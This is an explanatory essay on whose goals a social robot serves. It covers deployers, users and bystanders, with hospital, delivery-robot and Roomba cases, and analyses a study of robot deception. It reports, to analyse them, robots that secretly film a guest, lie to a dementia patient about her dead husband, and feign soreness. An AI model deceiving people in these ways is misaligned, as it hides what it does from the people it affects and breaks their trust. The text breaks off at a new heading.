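# Whose goals a social robot should serve when the people who deploy it and the people around it disagree

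## The parties around a social robot and the question of whose goals it serves

A robot housekeeper in a rented holiday house works for the owner, who put it there and set its tasks, while a guest lives alongside it. It appears able only to clean, but while cleaning it also records video, including when the guest is at home, without the guest's knowledge. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, presented a case like this to participants in an online experiment.

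In their version, the guest has read about a string of robberies in the area and cannot cancel the booking. The text does not state who wants the video or why. An owner might want to check the cleaning or have evidence if somebody breaks in. The guest would presumably prefer not to be filmed. The robot cannot satisfy both wishes, so somebody has to decide, in its design or settings, which one it follows.

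### Who stands around the robot

A social robot is a physically present robot that interacts with people through speech, gesture or a social role such as housekeeper or carer. Researchers don't agree on one definition. *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, a field study with older adults, cites one that requires an embodied agent belonging to a society of robots or humans, and another that requires only an agent to which interaction is important. Some definitions include chatbots, though according to *Health Care Social Robots in the Age of Generative AI*, a protocol for a literature review, most describe a physical body with at least some autonomy. Unlike a chatbot, which mostly deals with people who chose to open it, a robot in a hallway deals with everyone who walks by, so its physical presence gives more people a stake in what it does.

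| Party | Who this is | In the holiday house |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The company that designs, programs and updates the robot | The company that built the housekeeper |
| Deployer | The person or organisation that puts the robot in a place and sets its task | The owner |
| User | A person the robot serves or takes requests from, whether or not that person chose to have it there | The guest, whose rooms it cleans |
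| Bystander | A person in the same space who did not choose the robot and whom it does not serve | A friend of the guest who comes to dinner |
| Remote operator | A person who watches through the robot or steers it from a distance | A technician who looks through its camera to free it from under a bed |
| Principal | A party on whose behalf the robot acts and whose instructions count for it | The owner, and perhaps the guest |

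Most of these words describe where a person stands in relation to the robot, but "principal" is a status that somebody has to grant, and the dispute is over who should have it. Arnold and Scheutz (2017), in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, ask whether a robot works "at the behest of" the person in front of it, the medical provider or relatives who bought it, or the larger community. The robot would have a different principal in each case.

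Other documents use two of these terms differently. AI companies usually call the deployer the "operator", but in robotics an operator is more often someone who monitors or controls the machine behind the scenes, as in *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (Porfirio, McDermott and colleagues, 2026). The European Union's AI Act defines a deployer more narrowly. *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, covers a person or body using an AI system under its own authority, but excludes anyone who does so in a personal, non-professional activity. A daughter who buys a companion robot and sets it up in her father's flat is a deployer in the ordinary sense but presumably not under the Act. The Act's word for the maker is roughly "provider", which means whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name.

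One person can hold several roles, and their role can change with the robot's function. The guest is a user of the cleaning because they benefit from a clean room, but they did not choose the robot and had no say in its tasks. For the video recording, the guest is closer to a bystander, because the camera films them without benefiting them, unless it deters a burglar. The owner is the deployer of the whole robot and may well be the only user of the recordings.

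Roles overlap in a different way in *NarraGuide* (2025), a study in which people toured a museum remotely through a mobile robot. The participants watched through the robot, as remote operators do, but they were also its users, because the tour was for them. The other visitors were bystanders. The robot carried a recording notice, and most of the visitors who noticed the robot walked away. Seven participants enjoyed encountering people through the robot. One found bystanders annoying when they blocked the view, and another worried that they would hear her non-native English. Even a museum tour, then, could work against the interests of both users and bystanders.

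People within a deploying organisation may also disagree. *Into the Wild* (Ashkenazi, Skantze and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts to place a social robot in a student services centre and in a drop-in service for refugees and asylum seekers. Management, front-line workers and visitors were separate parties in both settings, and the researchers repeatedly failed to get approval before they won the staff's trust. What is described as the deployer's goal is often management's goal, and the front-desk staff have to work next to the robot.

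### Conflicts between goals and conflicts between norms

Two parties have a conflict of goals when they want different things from the robot and it cannot do both, such as when the owner wants a recording and the guest wants none. A conflict of norms is a clash between rules, and it can arise even when everybody wants the same outcome. Rosero and colleagues define a norm as a directive that enough members of a community demand of each other and that enough of them follow. For example, the norms of honesty and kindness conflict when a friend with a bad haircut asks for an opinion.

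The haircut example comes from the paper, which uses it to introduce two terms. The standing norm is the rule that normally applies, in this case honesty. The superseding norm is the weightier rule that someone invokes to justify breaking it. If the friend has been depressed lately, the norm of supporting a friend's mental health may supersede honesty, and a flattering answer may be the right one.

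The vocabulary comes from Will Bridewell and Alistair Isaac's *Reasoning About Deceit*, which draws a distinction that matters for robots with several masters. It describes ordinary speakers as trying to satisfy several standing norms together: be truthful, be polite, be brief, and be relevant. Sometimes a speaker ranks one norm above another. When Will asks whether he is a great singer, his good friend Alistair answers that he is the best. Alistair ranks politeness above truthfulness, but both are norms the two friends share. A used-car salesman who praises a car's wheels to keep the buyer from noticing its faults ranks his own goal of selling the car above all the shared norms. Bridewell and Isaac reserve the phrase "deception proper" for cases like the salesman's, where an ulterior motive ranks higher than the standing norms.

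The filming in the holiday house is a conflict of goals, though it can be restated as a conflict of norms. An owner who had to defend it would probably say that the robot must weigh two respectable values, safety and privacy, and that safety matters more. But the safety at stake is mainly that of the owner's property, while the privacy is the guest's alone. In the haircut case, the friend who loses the truth also gets the comfort, whereas here the owner benefits and the guest loses privacy.

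Not every such restatement is a disguise. Not being robbed is a good thing to want, and communities have norms that protect it. People also can't judge a demand on its merits until the person making it appeals to something beyond "I want this". Restating a goal this way helps people decide whether it is respectable at all, but it is much less useful for choosing between two respectable goals that belong to different people, because the restated goals no longer show whose they are.

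Researchers also translate conflicts between people into conflicts between values, for practical reasons. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) presents a benchmark of 8,707 household scenes, each with several actions that a robot could plausibly take next. In one, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman crouches crying, and the robot can mop the floor or try to comfort her. To label the actions, the researchers had language models simulate first-person reactions from the people affected by each scene, for or against every action, and then extract the value that each action puts first, such as safety, privacy or efficiency. The dataset's metadata still records the stakeholders, but the main scores compare only the value categories. The finding that the tested models favour safety over privacy therefore does not show whose safety or whose privacy was at stake.

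### Three kinds of robot deception

A deployer's goal can prevail without open disagreement if the other people in the room never learn of it, which is why deception keeps coming up in the literature on competing interests. In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher counts a robot's signal as deceptive when it breaks the expectations that people normally attach to such a signal and does so for an ulterior end. The signal can be speech or a humanlike gesture or appearance. The end may belong to the robot itself or, more likely with present designs, to a third party such as the manufacturer.

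He then sorts deception by what the misleading signal is about:

- External state deception misleads someone about the world outside the robot. A diagnostic robot gives a patient a false impression of their health to tempt them into treatment they do not need.
- Hidden state deception conceals an ability or activity that the robot has. A robot turns its eyes away from a person while a concealed camera goes on filming.
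- Superficial state deception signals an inner state or ability that the robot lacks. A shop robot helps to carry a couch and remarks that it will be sore tomorrow, an example that comes from Rosero and colleagues.

Danaher himself doubts that superficial state deception usually counts as deception. He argues that outward behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another's feelings, so a robot that consistently behaves as if it cared does not mislead people merely because it is a robot. Critics such as Sherry Turkle hold that simulated feeling is never feeling. Their dispute matters little to the holiday house case. The robot's role as housekeeper suggests that it only cleans, but it also has a camera, which makes this hidden state deception on either view.

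Classifying a deception this way does not show who benefits from it. The diagnostic robot's lie, an external state deception, serves whoever sells the treatment. In another vignette from Rosero and colleagues, a care robot tells Maria, a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease, that her husband will be home soon, although he died about three years ago. That lie is the same type of deception, but it is meant to spare Maria. Danaher therefore adds a separate test, which he calls the Cyrano de Bergerac question after Edmond Rostand's play. Cyrano writes love letters for the handsome Christian to send to Roxane, who falls in love with a man who does not exist. With a robot, as with Christian, one has to ask whose motives the signals serve.

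### How researchers have put the question

Arnold and Scheutz started from a complaint that studies in their own field, human-robot interaction, had mostly put one person in front of one robot with one task, as though nobody else had a stake in the exchange. In their view, even a private conversation involves wider interests, so they ask which interests define the "one-on-one space" between a person and a robot, and which take precedence.

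Arnold and Scheutz describe a case in which the interests fit together. A child in therapy steers a vehicle that could keep itself from hitting obstacles. The child's immediate interest is to avoid the obstacles, but the therapist wants the child to learn to steer, so the system can hold back some of its help. Nobody needs to hide this from the child, who could understand the design and work with it just as well. It helps that both interests are ultimately the child's own. Arnold and Scheutz find it much less clear what a robot should do when its user is in conflict with other people, for instance when a resident of a senior centre wants to tell it something in confidence that family and doctors might need to know. They expect such conflicts to be negotiated more than solved, possibly with no interest fully upheld, and they suggest that the robot may sometimes have to withdraw and leave the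 exchange to people.

Seven years later, Rosero and colleagues reached a similar question from experimental data. Their participants disapproved of the secret filming more than of the other deceptions, but the researchers pointed out that the people who deploy such a robot may not see it as deceptive or problematic. They wrote that the challenge is to determine and perhaps balance "whose goals and needs" are justifiable and should supersede those of others. This differs from the haircut example, where one norm superseded another rather than one party's goals superseding another's. Showing that kindness can outweigh honesty does not automatically show that the owner's goals can outweigh the guest's.

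Neither paper gives a rule for deciding whose goals a robot should serve. Arnold and Scheutz call for experiments that bring competing interests into the interaction, and Rosero and colleagues call for studies with real robots and a wider range of scenarios.

### Why "serve the user" does not settle it

With a social robot, unlike a word processor, the person who gives the commands is often not the person who benefits. Putting the user first therefore doesn't settle whose goals the robot should serve. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) reports that older adults in these settings are usually the intended beneficiaries but not always the main users of the interface. In a facility, staff read the alerts and interpret the sensor data, while in a private home relatives often handle the setup. The paper also notes that these groups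 have different priorities and that their interests can conflict.

Commands can also come from several people. *Considerations for End-User Development in the Caregiving Domain* (2024) describes caregivers who send a robot to check on residents, deliver medication or clear the dishes, and residents who would like it to fetch a library book or rearrange a shelf. Family, friends, administrators and activity coordinators may want to specify tasks as well. If the robot can make only one trip before lunch, an instruction to "serve the user" doesn't settle whether it should bring the medication or the library book. Most people would choose the medication, but they would be judging by urgency rather than by who the user is.

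Some researchers rank the parties whose goals a robot might serve, but their rankings differ. *Healthcare Robotics* (2017) groups direct robot users, clinicians and caregivers together as primary beneficiaries, so the parties most likely to disagree in a care home share the top rank. Health administrators come second. In the scheme that Porfirio and colleagues discuss, the primary users include the end users' family and friends, bystanders are secondary, and the administrators of large organisations are tertiary. The lowest rank therefore includes people who may have brought the robot in and may control what it does. Porfirio and colleagues object that such rankings centre on the primary user and frame everyone else's needs in terms of that person. The rankings were made to guide design and research attention, and a high rank does not give a party the right to be obeyed.

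Danaher argues that a companion robot can owe loyalty to the person who shares a life with it, ahead of its manufacturer or owner. He grants that a robot might have this relationship with many end users at once and that its duties to them might conflict, and he compares it to a person with more than one friend. The comparison is fair, but a person whose friends are quarrelling can't work out what to do from a duty of loyalty to both, so the difficulty remains even if a robot puts its end users first.

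Under the rule, the robot in the holiday house has two users. The guest uses the cleaning and the owner uses the video, so a robot that films while it mops is serving a user with each function. Calling the guest the real user assumes that the guest's goals come first, and that assumption needs a reason beyond the meaning of "user". The rule also doesn't cover a friend who comes to dinner, whom the robot films but does not serve.

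## How a deployer's goals get into a robot, and where they collide with other people's

Much of a deployer's influence over a robot comes from decisions that the people who live with it never see. Before the guest arrives, the owner of the holiday house has chosen a robot with a camera, put it in the house and switched on recording, so the owner doesn't have to give it any order that the guest could overhear. The maker also influences the robot through the software it supplies and later changes.

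The table applies six routes to the holiday house. Only the filming comes from the vignette by Rosero and colleagues; the other details are hypothetical.

| Route | What goes in | What the robot then does | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and site | The owner puts a cleaning robot in rooms that the guest rents | It cleans around the guest | The guest, who has to keep out of its way |
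| Settings and prompts | The owner switches on recording | It films while it mops | The guest and any visitors |
| Measures of success | The owner judges it by the number of rooms it cleans | It starts at six in the morning | The guest, who wakes up |
| Data sent back | The maker wants pictures of real homes to train its software | It uploads images | Everyone in the pictures |
| Remote operators | The maker offers help from a technician | It streams its camera view when it gets stuck | Whoever is in the room |
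| Later updates | The maker adds face recognition | It starts to identify visitors | Visitors, who don't know that anything has changed |

Most of the field evidence is about delivery robots and vacuum cleaners, which are social robots only in a loose sense. But they share corridors, pavements and homes with people who didn't choose them, and they get their deployer's goals in the same ways as social robots.

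### The choice of task and site

Hospitals buy delivery robots so that staff can spend less time carrying things. *Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) uses ethnographic data to examine how staff at one hospital responded to TUG, a box-shaped robot that travelled through corridors and lifts on its own and announced its deliveries aloud. Staff in the post-partum units, which care for mothers after birth, fitted it into their routines, but in the medical units it disrupted work and staff resisted it.

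Mutlu and Forlizzi trace the difference to the patients, who shaped each unit's workflow, goals and use of space. The medical units had little tolerance for interruptions, and traffic and clutter in their corridors repeatedly stopped the robot. Staff there also felt that its drawbacks outweighed its benefits. In *A robot as a co-worker?*, a short summary of the research, Boinot (2010) reports that oncology staff often had to drop a task to take a patient to the operating room. The robot ran to fixed hours and needed somebody to load linen into its tray, so if nobody was free, the linen didn't move. In the post-natal unit, a maintenance worker who had no patients to transport was always there to load it.

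The staff's remarks about the robot differed as much as their routines did. *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a blog post about the study, quotes a member of the nursing staff who threatened to "kick you in your camera" when TUG kept announcing itself while they were on the phone. Some staff did kick it. A worker on the post-natal ward called it "my buddy". One hospital can't show how common either reaction is, but the comparison is useful because the robot was the same while the work around it differed. The hospital wanted the robot to make deliveries everywhere, but only some units had the time those deliveries took.

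In a Danish hospital, much of the trouble caused by robots fell on people who got nothing from them. The hospital had installed the robots in 2016 to spare its kitchen staff from moving heavy carts through the basement. *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals* (Tornbjerg and Kanstrup, 2021) draws on interviews with 26 employees, 16 of them kitchen staff, and observations of two of the robots at work. Porters used the same narrow hallways and had little room to get past the robots, which drove slowly, often down the middle, and stopped whenever their sensors registered somebody too close. Frustrated workers switched robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them.

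This conflict between the hospital and its porters made things worse for the kitchen staff, whom the hospital had wanted to help. They could no longer rely on the robots, and eight of the 16 went back to doing some of the robots' tasks themselves. The hospital had not run a pilot, which Tornbjerg and Kanstrup think might have revealed the problems in time.

A company that sends robots along a pavement affects people who have no connection with it. In *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023) studied Starship's knee-high, six-wheeled delivery robots. They recorded about 12 hours of video over three days in Milton Keynes and Northampton, and observed for a week in Tallinn. They went through the recordings moment by moment to see how people adjusted to an approaching robot, rather than counting reactions.

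Some people helped the robots and a few got in their way, but most hardly seemed to notice them and made room anyway. A window cleaner stopped work to let a robot through. When it slowed down where a person would have hurried, the cleaner told it to "hurry up" and gave it a little kick. A restaurant worker pulled in a trolley and waited until the robot had gone by to put down a traffic cone. Two people walking side by side fell into single file and squeezed past a lamp post. Another pedestrian nearly tripped when the robot in front braked for no visible reason.

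Pelikan and colleagues call this "accommodation work" and argue that the deliveries depend on it as well as on the company's technology. They add that accommodating a robot doesn't mean accepting it. Their recordings can't show how often people minded. Each adjustment was small, and people make similar ones for prams and for each other. But another pedestrian usually gives way in return, and the robots did this poorly.

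### Settings and prompts

Settings determine how a robot behaves once it is in place, and a deployer who keeps the maker's defaults is also making a choice. TUG announced itself the same way on every ward. According to *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, Mutlu thought this happened to suit the relaxed post-natal ward, while oncology staff found it demanding and attention-seeking.

Even a setting that protects bystanders can inconvenience them. The robots in the Danish basement drove slowly and stopped often for safety, which held up the porters. On the road, caution can disadvantage the deployer instead. At crossings in Estonia, Starship's robots and drivers used to wait for each other to go first. The drivers eventually learned that the robots would always wait and stopped giving way, although the law there treats the robots as pedestrians.

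Deployers can also choose how a robot looks, but a friendly appearance doesn't guarantee that people will like it. Darling (2022), in *Why We Love Some Robots and Hate Others*, describes Marty, a 1.9-metre robot with large googly eyes that patrolled a grocery store, looked for spills and paged employees to clean them up. The customers disliked it. They presumably benefited from a dry floor, but the robot was there to work for the store and offered little to the people who met it in the aisles.

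If a robot talks through a language model, deployers can also write their goals in ordinary language, in a prompt the model receives before the conversation starts. A shop might instruct its robot to bring up the extended warranty whenever a customer hesitates over a price. Anyone can notice that a robot is slow or loud, but the customer hears only a helpful suggestion and can't tell that the shop asked for it.

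### Measures of success

The deployer's measure of success affects which complaints lead to a change. If a hospital counts completed trips, a delivery that interrupts an oncology nurse scores the same as one that a maintenance worker is happy to unload. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) argues that hospitals should judge the effect on staff by scheduled work and by when the freed time falls, not by trip counts alone. Timing matters because staff may be able to sit down with a patient if they have ten free minutes in a row, but probably not if those minutes are scattered.

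MultiCare, a health system in Washington State, introduced 14 delivery robots called Moxi in 2023 and had suspended the programme by 2025. *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed* reports that nurses found the robots annoying and in the way, while administrators concluded that they didn't make financial sense. Since both groups had reason to drop Moxi, the case doesn't show whose view would have prevailed if the robots had annoyed the nurses but saved money. ChristianaCare, another American health system, had nurses lead its three-year robot pilot, whose explicit goal was to protect their time for patient care. The nurses who had to work with those robots therefore helped decide what counted as success.

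A company finds it harder to measure its effect on strangers. Dobrosovestnova and Weiss (2024), in *What we Learn on the Streets*, interviewed a co-founder of Starship and two members of its technical teams. Starship both makes and deploys its robots, so the interviews give a deployer's view as well as an engineer's. The account may well be favourable, because there were only three interviewees and they had asked to agree on the content before publication.

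The Starship interviewees avoid the word "user" and distinguish customers, who have a formal relationship with the company, from everyone else, whom they just call people. One of them estimated that formal interactions make up about one percent of the total, and said that most of the company's work affects "people without relationships to us and without feedback to us". When Starship considers changing a robot, it estimates how often a problem occurs, how much it matters and what a fix would take, in numbers if possible. Broken flags are easy to count, and the company decided to make them cheaper, but it has no comparable way to count the pedestrians who step aside.

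Starship does give these people some thought. The interviewees had considered how a robot might cause an elderly person to fall, and the company works with wheelchair users, who, like the robot, can't easily get off a kerb to make room. One interviewee said that disabled people had been "much more vocal as a group". Dobrosovestnova and Weiss take this as a sign that a group's influence over the design depends partly on its power to organise and speak up. They suspect that human delivery couriers, for example, remain only partly visible to the company.

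### Data sent back to the maker

A robot can also collect data for its maker while it does its job. In 2020, iRobot had employees and paid volunteers run development versions of its Roomba J7 vacuum cleaner in their homes. As they cleaned, the robots captured images that iRobot wanted for training its object recognition software. iRobot sent images to outside companies for labelling, including Scale AI, which hires contractors around the world to mark what is in a picture. According to HotHardware, Scale AI received more than two million images from iRobot.

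Contractors in Venezuela worked on some of these pictures, in which faces were visible. That autumn, workers posted at least 15 of the images in online groups where they discussed their work, on Facebook and elsewhere. One image showed a woman on the toilet, and another showed a minor. Guo (2022) made the leak public in *Screenshots from Roomba video recording of a woman on the toilet*, an article for MIT Technology Review.

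iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI shortly after the magazine asked for comment. Its chief executive, Colin Angle, defended the collection of images as necessary for training. He also stressed that iRobot's customers had not supplied the pictures, and that the employees and paid collectors who did had agreed to it in writing.

Nearly a dozen participants then came forward to say they felt misled, according to MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023). Some had received gift cards worth between $30 and $120 for weeks of testing. The general agreement they had signed let iRobot use images for machine learning, but didn't mention that other people would look at them. An iRobot spokesman replied that tests that gathered images for labelling had their own specific terms. One tester, who worked in IT, thought iRobot had disclosed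 the recording responsibly and criticised only how it handled the data afterwards. Others hadn't expected so much human viewing of the images, or hadn't known that the images would leave the country.

Even if those signatures counted as consent, each came from one person, and a robot vacuum cleaner films everyone at home. The agreement encouraged testers to remove anything sensitive from the rooms where the robot ran, and gave children as an example. iRobot wanted the pictures but left it to parents to keep their children out of them. MIT Technology Review also reports that the privacy advocate Albert Fox Cahn objected to a single tester consenting for the whole household.

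### Remote operators

Strangers saw inside people's homes after the event in the Roomba trial, but with some newer robots they can watch live. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid household robot that costs $20,000 or $499 a month, with the first American deliveries planned for 2026. NEO did nothing autonomously in a test with a Wall Street Journal reporter (Fortune, 2025). For complicated chores, a 1X employee wearing a virtual reality headset controls the robot and looks through its cameras.

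The owner schedules these remote-operator sessions to get chores done, such as loading the dishwasher. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* explains that the sessions also help 1X train NEO's software. Anyone else in the kitchen is therefore in view for the benefit of both the owner and 1X.

Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions* lists the safeguards 1X promised at the launch: operators would need the owner's approval, would see people only as blurred shapes and would have to respect no-go zones that the user sets in an app. Reports disagreed on some details. Robots in Life's *1X NEO by 1X Technologies*, an unofficial catalogue entry, describes blurring that "can be" applied, which could mean that someone has to turn it on. Particle.news reported that early buyers had to accept data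 collection in their homes, while BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* mentioned that they could opt out of some of it.

Nearly all of these controls belong to the person who bought the robot. A visitor or a cleaner can't approve a session or draw a no-go zone, and presumably neither can a teenage son. Blurring could protect people who have never seen the app, but only if it is on by default. Even then, blurring the operator's live view wouldn't by itself blur a stored recording. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* raises the possibility that police with a search warrant, or an intruder, could obtain data from a household robot. That could happen even if neither the owner nor 1X wanted it to.

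### Later updates

People can get used to a robot and then find that it has changed. Starship's engineers were surprised when passers-by started to help robots in difficulty, and the company later gave the robots a way to ask for help aloud. The interviewees described this feature as cheap and nice to have, but they don't rely on it. They would rather send a robot on a longer route than have it wait at a crossing where somebody must press a button. They also observed that people like it when the robots talk.

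Such a request may burden some passers-by more than others. In *Inconsequential Encounters*, a dissertation on Starship's robots in Tallinn, Dobrosovestnova (2025) looks at "forgotten" participants who are not the robots' main users. She combined observations, interviews, online material and surveys, and found that people could see helping a robot as care, as work or as an unnecessary dependency. Freeing a robot from the snow might take ten seconds and be very little loss to someone who does it out of kindness, but a person who sees it as unpaid work for a delivery company has a reason to resent being asked.

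Updates can also favour bystanders. At the time of the interviews, Starship was improving its robots' ability to detect wheelchairs and pushchairs. Aethon, the maker of TUG, used Mutlu and Forlizzi's findings to improve its robot, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist*. In both cases the maker decided what to change, and a maker's priorities can shift when it gets a new owner. Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* reports that Serve Robotics, a food delivery robot company, bought Moxi's maker for $29 million. Hospitals, which pay a recurring fee for Moxi, can therefore end up depending on a company they didn't choose.

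### Conflicts that better engineering would not remove

A rough way to sort these cases is to imagine that the robot works exactly as its designers intended and ask who would still object. The nurse on the phone probably wouldn't if TUG could recognize a bad moment and wait quietly. The pedestrian who nearly tripped probably wouldn't either, because nobody at Starship wanted the robot to brake like that. Loading the linen would still take somebody's time, but the hospital could solve that by giving someone the job.

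The porters in the Danish basement are a mixed case. Faster robots that kept to one side would annoy them less, but the hallway would still be narrow, and the porters would still be making room for machines that only helped the kitchen. The hospital could also let the robots carry some of the porters' loads, so that the porters benefited too, even if the robots drove no better.

iRobot's case contains two conflicts that are easy to run together. The leak served nobody's goals, and tighter control over who could export an image might have prevented it. The labelling, however, was part of the plan. As long as iRobot needs people to label pictures of real homes, a tester who doesn't want strangers to look at their living room can't have what they want from a robot that sends those pictures. Something similar may happen with NEO. 1X describes remote operation as a short-term measure on the way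 to full autonomy, according to BGR. An autonomous NEO would no longer need an operator to look through its cameras, but the company might still want the recordings.

Better engineering could worsen the conflict between Starship and human couriers, because a delivery robot that never gets stuck serves Starship better and competes more strongly for the couriers' work. Dobrosovestnova calls for more research on displaced labour and on workers whose jobs were already precarious.

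In the holiday house, the answer depends on why the owner wants the video. If the worry is burglary, a door sensor or a camera that runs only while the guest is out would largely meet the need without filming the guest. But the owner may want to know how many people are sleeping there or how they treat the furniture. In that case the owner wants to record the guest's behaviour, and no improvement to the robot can provide that recording without filming the guest.

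## How people judge a robot that hides what it is doing

The guest in the holiday house can't object to a recording they don't know about. Rosero and colleagues put the case to outsiders who were told about the recording. They recruited 507 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept the 498 who answered properly. Each person read one of three short stories, assigned at random, and then judged the robot in it. The task took about five minutes.

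### The three stories and the questions

The stories match Danaher's three kinds of deception. For hidden state deception, readers got the housekeeper robot that secretly films a guest called Alex.

The story used for external state deception is about a care robot that tells Maria her dead husband will be home soon. The story makes the alternatives to lying look poor. The truth may bring back painful memories, Maria will probably ask again if the robot ignores her, and asking her doctor for help every time isn't feasible.

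In the scenario for superficial state deception, a research group has put a robot in a shop to see how the employees adjust to it. While carrying a couch with a worker named Anita, the robot says it will be sore and complains that "we" don't get paid enough. Anita is concerned, tells it to stop and asks another worker to take over.

Readers first rated the robot's behaviour from -100 (disapprove) to +100 (approve). They then said whether it was deceptive, and rated how deceptive it was from 0 to 100. Finally, they wrote down which behaviour they had in mind, how they would justify it and whether anyone else in the story had been deceptive.

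| | Lie to Maria | Secret filming | Claim to be sore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 169 | 161 | 166 |
| Mean approval (-100 to +100) | 22.7 | -74.6 | -39.3 |
| Mean deceptiveness (0 to 100) | 62.4 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
| "Yes", it was deceptive | 93 | 117 | 92 |
| "No" | 38 | 12 | 36 |
| "Not sure" | 38 | 32 | 38 |
| Offered one of the common justifications | 98 | 38 | 45 |
| Called it unjustifiable | 10 | 58 | 38 |
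| Thought nobody else was deceptive | 132 | 32 | 123 |

The paper's percentages don't always match its counts, so the counts are safer to use. For example, the paper reports that 85% of the people who read the filming scenario blamed somebody besides the robot, but its counts give 129 of 161, or 80%. The three groups also add up to 496 people, two fewer than the reported total.

### What the readers approved of

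Readers disapproved of the filming most and found it the most deceptive, but deceptiveness alone can't explain how much they approved. They rated the lie to Maria and the robot's claim to be sore as almost equally deceptive, yet mean approval of the two differed by 62 points, with one above neutral and the other below. The story people read accounted for about 35% of the variation in approval but only about 6% of the variation in ratings of deceptiveness. Most readers in each group called the robot deceptive, so the groups differed mainly over whether the deception was acceptable.

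Readers within each group also disagreed with one another. Approval of the lie to Maria had a mean of 22.7 and a standard deviation of 59.4, so many readers must have disapproved of it. Ratings of the filming varied less, with a standard deviation of 47.2.

Contrary to Danaher's view, most readers of the sore robot's story called the robot deceptive. The researchers had expected more uncertainty about this story because philosophers disagree about simulated feeling, but just as many readers were unsure about the lie to Maria, and only slightly fewer about the filming.

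The researchers asked readers "How would you justify what the robot did?", which invites them to defend the robot. Even so, 58 readers of the filming story said nothing could justify it. Of the 38 who offered a common justification, 23 mentioned robberies or safety and 15 thought the video was for checking the cleaning. Some of these justifications took the owner's side. One reader whom the researchers counted under safety suggested that the robot was making sure guests didn't break the house rules, which protects the owner from the guest.

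The other two robots got more sympathetic explanations. For the lie to Maria, 64 readers mentioned preventing harm and 34 mentioned sparing her feelings, although the two are hard to tell apart. For the robot that claimed to be sore, 44 readers thought it was trying to bond with its co-workers. Another 46 readers of that story said the robot was only following its program or couldn't deceive anyone, compared with 25 for the filming story and 14 for the lie.

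### Whom the readers blamed

The filming story doesn't mention an owner, yet 111 readers named the property's owner or manager as another deceiver. Sixteen named the robot's programmer or creator. In the other two groups, most readers blamed only the robot. A research group had put the sore robot in the store and presumably wanted it to complain of soreness, but only one reader blamed the researchers. Seventeen blamed Anita or her co-workers.

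One possible reason for the difference is that a secret recording only makes sense if somebody wants to watch it, while a complaint about sore muscles can seem like a quirk of the machine. Rosero and colleagues suggest that people see a robot like the housekeeper as a "vessel" through which somebody else deceives.

People don't always hold the person behind a robot responsible for what it does. The paper also describes research by Gratch and Fast in which students received harsh feedback while they studied for an exam. The students placed less blame on the source of the feedback when they believed it was an AI agent that somebody had programmed in advance than when they believed it was an avatar that a person was controlling live. A deployer might therefore escape some blame by acting through a machine. The owner of the holiday house did not, perhaps because it was so obvious who benefited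 from the filming.

### The kind of deception or the person who benefits

Each kind of deception appeared in only one story, a limitation that Rosero and colleagues acknowledge, and the stories also differ in who benefits. The lie is meant to spare Maria, the person who hears it. The filming serves the owner against the guest's interests. The robot's claim to be sore serves, at most, a research project, and a human colleague has to carry the couch instead. Somebody who cared only about who gains from a deception could therefore have given much the same ratings as somebody who cared only about its kind.

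The stories also differ in other ways. Maria's story gives the robot an explicit reason and few alternatives, but readers have to guess why the housekeeper is filming. Maria's illness keeps her from remembering that her husband is dead, while Alex could easily understand a notice about a camera. The researchers suspect that readers disliked the robot that falsely complained of soreness partly because its complaint made extra work for someone else.

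A cleaner experiment would keep the robot's behaviour the same and change only its purpose. Suppose that a robot looks after a care home resident who has no dementia. Six hypothetical stories could separate the kind of deception from the beneficiary:

| What the robot does | Purpose that benefits the resident | Purpose that benefits the care home |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely says that the night nurse is busy (external state) | She goes back to sleep, as her doctor advised | The home can manage with fewer nurses |
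| Films her room without telling her (hidden state) | Staff can see if she falls | The home has evidence if her family complains |
| Says that it is tired during her exercises (superficial state) | She rests before she hurts herself | It can move on to the next resident sooner |

If the kind of deception matters most, we should expect readers to condemn the filming whatever its purpose. If the beneficiary matters most, approval should drop from the middle column to the right-hand column in every row. Both could matter, and the purpose could make more difference for some kinds of deception than for others. In that case, the owner of the holiday house might be able to make a hidden camera acceptable by using it to protect the guest.

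The design can't remove every difference between the kinds of deception. Filming takes away some of the resident's privacy even when it is for her own good, while a robot that pretends to be tired does her very little harm. The researchers could ask readers to rate the benefit and the harm separately, then check how much of the disapproval each explains. They would also need several stories for each condition, so that one unusually touching or creepy example didn't decide the result. With the 130 readers per group that Rosero and colleagues planned for, six groups would take 780 people. Detecting whether the purpose matters more for one kind of deception than another would probably take more.

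Neither such an experiment nor a replication of the original seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, though a small one could easily have gone unnoticed.

The experiment should also vary the role readers imagine themselves in. The original participants were neither guests in the house nor owners who had paid for the robot. They learned about the camera from the last paragraph of a story, whereas Alex never learns about it. Many of them have probably stayed in a rented house, which may have led them to side with Alex. Some readers could have been asked to imagine that they owned the house, to test whether deployers would judge the filming more kindly, although these readers would only be imagining the cost of a burglary.

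The readers in the experiment can't speak for Maria either, since they could only judge what would be good for her. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025), a review of earlier research, examines how people with dementia themselves perceive social robots, and which of their responses suggest that a robot is actually deceiving them.

### Whether a hidden camera is a betrayal

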